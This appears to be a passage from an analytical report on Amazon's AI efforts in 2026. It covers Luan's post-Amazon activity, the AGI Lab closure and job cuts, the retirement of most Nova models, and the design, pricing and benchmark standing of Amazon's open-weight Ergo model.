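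No public evidence shows that he had spoken to investors before he resigned, or that any had made him an offer, so it is still an inference that money drew him away. The sums are also small compared with his own estimate of what AGI would cost. Even $1.2 billion is about an eighth of the cost of the cheapest cluster he described, although a startup can rent chips and raise more money later. The funding boom explains well why he could afford to leave in early 2026, and his stated wish to do research full time better explains why he wanted to.

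### What he has done since

Searches for Luan's name on 6 December 2026 found no public record that he had started a new company or raised funding for one. The searches did not cover company registers or the startups of all his former colleagues, so he may have a company that he hasn't announced. GeekWire's page of stories about him listed none about a new venture as of 22 July.

Luan's only known activity since leaving Amazon is an angel investment in the startup Primitive Labs, reported by GeekWire. Rohit Talluri, Jean Farmer and Gabriel Fong started the company in San Francisco after working in Amazon's AGI organisation and AWS. It is building agents that simulate a business's customers, so that product teams can see how people might react to a new feature before releasing it. Primitive Labs didn't disclose how much it had raised. GeekWire listed Luan only as a backer, and there is no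 sign that he works there.

Luan moved faster last time, starting Adept about two months after he left Google. More than nine months have passed since he left Amazon, three times as long as Humans& or LeCun's company took to announce a huge first funding round. He may be working quietly until he has something to show, or he may have joined an existing lab without saying so. His promise to "cook up something new" makes it more likely that he is starting his own company, but he never wrote that he was.

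## What Amazon did with the lab and its models afterwards

Bryan Silverthorn, who was already running the lab's research on training agent models, led the AGI Lab after Luan left, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser whose 2026 event had a speaker from Amazon's AGI organisation. No other report seems to name a successor, and the date he took over isn't public. DeSantis remained in charge of the wider organisation. The lab lasted a little under five months after Luan's departure.

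### The July job cuts

Amazon confirmed on Wednesday 22 July 2026 that it was cutting jobs in the AGI organisation. A spokesperson said that building large models "remains one of the most important things we're working on", but that the company was "sharpening" its focus (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Amazon didn't say how many people it was cutting. It promised US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, and they could also qualify for severance.

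Some employees wrote online that day that the cuts had affected them. They worked under Adeeb Shanaa, vice president of AGI data services, and Vishal Sharma, vice president of AGI information, according to *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) says Amazon also cut jobs in model customisation and post-training. The post-training cuts are a little odd, because Amazon's executives had reportedly told teams at the start of the year to focus on that work. They may have changed their minds in six months, or cut only a few of those jobs.

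Later that week, The Information reported that Amazon was also closing the AGI Lab's San Francisco site, and a spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire. The lab had employed about 80 people at its peak, but had probably shrunk by then. Amazon said the affected staff could look for other roles in the company, but did not say how many found one.

Amazon described this as closing a site, while most news reports said it had closed the lab. There is no sign that the lab carried on as a separate group elsewhere. The lab also had people in Boston earlier in the year, and it is unclear what happened to them.

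### Winding down most of Nova

On Tuesday 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun phasing out most of its main Nova models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). Business Insider's sources named the Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas models. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*, some employees said these were in "KTLO" ("keep the lights on") mode. Engineers keep software in this mode running for existing customers but do little new work on it.

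| Model or service | What it does | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Complex reasoning with text and images | End of life set for 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Canvas | Makes images | End of life set for 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Reel | Makes video | End of life set for 30 September 2026 |
| Nova 2 Omni | Handles several kinds of media | Maintenance only, with no end date as of 30 July |
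| Nova 2 Lite | Cheap everyday reasoning | Continued |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Spoken conversation | Continued, with a newer version by October |
| Nova Forge | Lets customers build their own versions of Nova | Continued |
| Nova Act | Runs agents in a web browser | Continued |

AWS was about to shut down three of the four models, so "keep the lights on" overstated the support they would get. After a model's end-of-life date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement. Before that date, AWS turns away new customers and may cut off existing ones who haven't used the model for 15 days.

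AWS had started retiring the models well before July. Its retirement schedule, *Model lifecycle*, shows that it moved Canvas to "legacy" status on 30 March. AWS's *Nova Premier* specifies a legacy period of at least six months, so AWS should have given notice on Premier by mid-March to retire it in September. However, the same page says Premier would not reach end of life before 31 October, which conflicts with the September date. Amazon had therefore decided to retire at least one of the four models months before the job cuts, and within about a month of Luan's departure. Amazon kept Nova Act, the product of Luan's lab.

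Omni had the shortest run. Amazon presented it in December 2025 as a preview for Nova Forge customers and reportedly stopped prioritizing it within eight months.

It was less clear what "continued" meant for the other models. 李 wrote that they would still be maintained, whereas eWeek wrote that their development would reportedly continue, which would be much better for customers. eWeek was right about at least the speech model, because Amazon had added Nova 2.5 Sonic to its published line-up by 22 October. But several employees said Amazon had disclosed little about its plans for Nova, and that people inside the company were also unsure of its direction.

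Amazon told PYMNTS that it was still investing in Nova and that its commitment to building advanced models was "as strong as it's ever been". But its October line-up no longer included Premier, Omni, Reel or Canvas, and Amazon called Nova Pro its most capable model. This was apparently the first-generation Nova Pro, since Amazon puts a 2 in the names of newer models.

Amazon also said that more than 50,000 customers used Nova. Bedrock as a whole had over 300,000 active customers by December, according to *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026). If Amazon counts both the same way, only about one in six Bedrock customers used Nova.

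### Did Amazon leave the frontier race?

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* argued that Amazon had "quit a race it never led" and had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself". It noted that Amazon's own models had made little impact, that the company had invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and that Prasad and Luan had both left before the cuts. Amazon said it was closing one site and that its frontier model research would continue under Pieter Abbeel, who had led that team since December.

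Closing Luan's lab is weak evidence that Amazon had given up on frontier models, because the lab built browser agents, not frontier models. Its most recent work used a model from another Amazon team. The Next Web described the lab's job as making agents more useful to businesses, and it was right that Nova had never been a leading model.

Business Insider's report weakened the argument, because its sources said Amazon was moving engineers and computing power into a new flagship model. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, also for The Next Web, still called this a retreat, but she described it as a bet on building "one genuinely competitive foundation model", which means Amazon was still trying. (She also wrote that the lab had closed months earlier, but it had closed only about a week before.) The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*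 concluded from the same Business Insider report that Amazon "isn't exiting the AI race".

Amazon somewhat understated the change by calling it "sharpening our focus", since it was giving up whole kinds of model. In 2024 Prasad had given video generation as a reason for Amazon to build its own models, but less than two years later the company was retiring Reel, its video model.

### Ergo

Peter DeSantis announced Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Anyone can download Ergo, run it on their own machines and modify it. Amazon designed it for software engineering and for agents that work through long tasks.

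Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary language model passes every token through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into parallel pieces called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the model combines their results.

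According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the model has 256 of these experts and uses 8 at a time, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Eight out of 256 is about 3%, but the active share is higher because the shared expert and some other parts of the network always run.

This design saves computation but not memory. Ergo does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 55 billion parameters, but all 1.1 trillion of its parameters have to stay in memory because the router could choose any expert next. The smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, so a company that wants to run Ergo itself needs expensive servers. Ergo's licence is Amazon's own rather than a standard open-source one.

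Ergo can take in about a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000. It handles only text, so it can't process screenshots or diagrams, which is a significant limit for a model meant for agents.

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. Reading a million tokens of documents and writing 100,000 tokens of summaries would cost $1.30, compared with $2.25 for Nova 2 Pro and 55 cents for Nova 2 Lite. Agents often resend the same text at each step, and the price for Ergo to read text stored from earlier is 3 cents per million tokens.

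It is also fast. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) puts its speed on Amazon's Trainium3 chips at over 400 tokens per second, and a "turbo" mode can reach 2,200. A 10,000-token answer would take about 25 seconds at the standard speed and less than 5 in turbo mode. The turbo mode was in limited preview at launch, and Amazon hadn't announced a price for it.

The extra speed comes from dividing the work between two kinds of chip. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at the same time, so this step mostly needs raw computing power. It generates its response one token at a time and has to fetch parameters from memory for each, so memory speed limits this step. In Amazon's new Trainium3SR system, Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a second chip with a faster type of memory, called SRAM, generates the response. Jassy had predicted this kind of gain when he put models and chips under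 the same executive.

### How Ergo compares with its rivals

Amazon (2026) published results comparing Ergo with open models and the best closed ones. The selection below includes two Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
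|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
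| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own coding test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo is very good for an open model. It beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, by only about three points or less. The AutomationBench-AA result is more convincing because its scores all come from an independently run leaderboard, while Amazon ran DeepSWE itself.

Amazon's headline charts show Ergo second on both tests, but they omit Fable 5.2. In Amazon's full table, Fable 5.2 beats Ergo on both, which puts Ergo third.

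The gap is much larger on some other tests. Ergo scored about half as much as the three closed models on FrontierSWE v2, and less than a third as much as Fable 5.2 on Ultra Long Horizon. The latter result is disappointing for a model Amazon sells for long tasks, although Ergo did better on that test than every other open model Amazon tested.

Amazon also reported that Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests. Among open models from all countries, it ranked first on four and second to Kimi on three. Three of those four wins were on Amazon's own tests, which use tasks from its businesses, including retail and chip design.

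Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of training and considers them the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems. That is reasonable, because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. But Amazon chose the tasks, and an Amazon model may have learned from similar work, so the results probably overstate Ergo's performance a little.

On AI SWE, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi took 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Ergo also succeeded more often. If the averages include failed attempts, each solved task cost about $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi, a saving of 20%, compared with the 10% Amazon advertised.

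Another outside result was less favorable. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported Ergo's score on the Agent Arena Index, which ranks models on agent tasks. Ergo led American open models by only four points over Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, and ranked fourth among all open models and 32nd overall. Inkling remained stronger at general chat.

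Gualtieri told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He thought its main use was to let Amazon offer customers an open model that isn't Chinese. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had chosen to compete on cost and efficiency, and had accepted that it must take "a step backwards to take more steps forwards".

Both comments fit the scores. Many companies that want to run a model on their own servers have good reason to try Ergo. A company that wants the most capable model and is happy to use it through the cloud will still choose Claude or GPT, which AWS also sells.

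### Who built it, and was it the promised flagship?

Amazon's Frontier Model Research team, which Abbeel leads, wrote the launch announcement. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, calls Ergo the first model from that team, which Amazon had assembled 11 months earlier under DeSantis. A model this large takes a long time to build, so the team was probably already working on it when Amazon closed the San Francisco site. It is unknown whether anyone from Luan's lab joined the work.

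It is also unclear whether Amazon trained Ergo from scratch, including pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Herrera reports only that Amazon did the post-training on a mix of chips that included Trainium. Haranas calls Ergo "internally developed", but a company could say that about somebody else's open model after doing a lot of post-training on it. Amazon probably did pretrain Ergo itself, since it had already built several base models for Nova and had a team dedicated to that work.

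Ergo is probably the flagship model that Business Insider's sources described in July. They said Abbeel's team would show a new foundation model at re:Invent, and it did. They also said Amazon might keep the Nova name, which it didn't. Amazon never confirmed the July forecast, so it could still be developing a larger or closed model.

Ergo is strong evidence against The Next Web's claim that Amazon had stopped trying, but weaker evidence that Amazon is back to building frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best of their time. Ergo reads only text, specialises in software and agents, and trails well behind the leaders on several hard tests. Amazon is still competing, but it has fewer models than before and remains behind the leaders.

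### What became of Nova Act

Nova Act, which the lab had made, was still on sale after the lab closed in July. Amazon still listed it on 22 October, the latest clear evidence of its status. Nothing suggests that Amazon had withdrawn it by early December, but nothing from that month confirms that it was still available.

There is also little sign that Amazon had improved Nova Act much. In October it still ran on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, as it had when the paid service opened ten months earlier. Ergo can't simply replace that model, because Nova Act works from screenshots and Ergo can't read images. Amazon would have to add vision to Ergo or redesign Nova Act to work from a page's text and code.

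AWS was putting plenty of effort into other products for agents, including AgentCore, a set of tools for running them, and a $1 billion programme to send engineers to help customers build them. At re:Invent it added Greenlight, which lets a company set rules that an agent cannot override, such as requiring a person to approve large bank transfers. AWS can earn money from these products whichever company's model the agent uses.

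### Did Luan's exit lead to any of this?

None of the coverage shows that Luan's departure caused the cuts, the closure or the change of models. The Star mentions it as background, and Millward lists him among AGI executives who had recently left. The Next Web comes closest to linking them, writing that losing two leaders and a lab in quick succession "says a lot", but it gives no evidence of a causal link.

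Luan's departure may have made the closure easier, since a group without its founder has fewer people to argue for it. Or he may have seen in February that DeSantis wanted fewer projects and guessed that his lab would be closed. Both ideas are speculation, and DeSantis's preference for focusing on a few models would explain most of the July decisions even if Luan had stayed.
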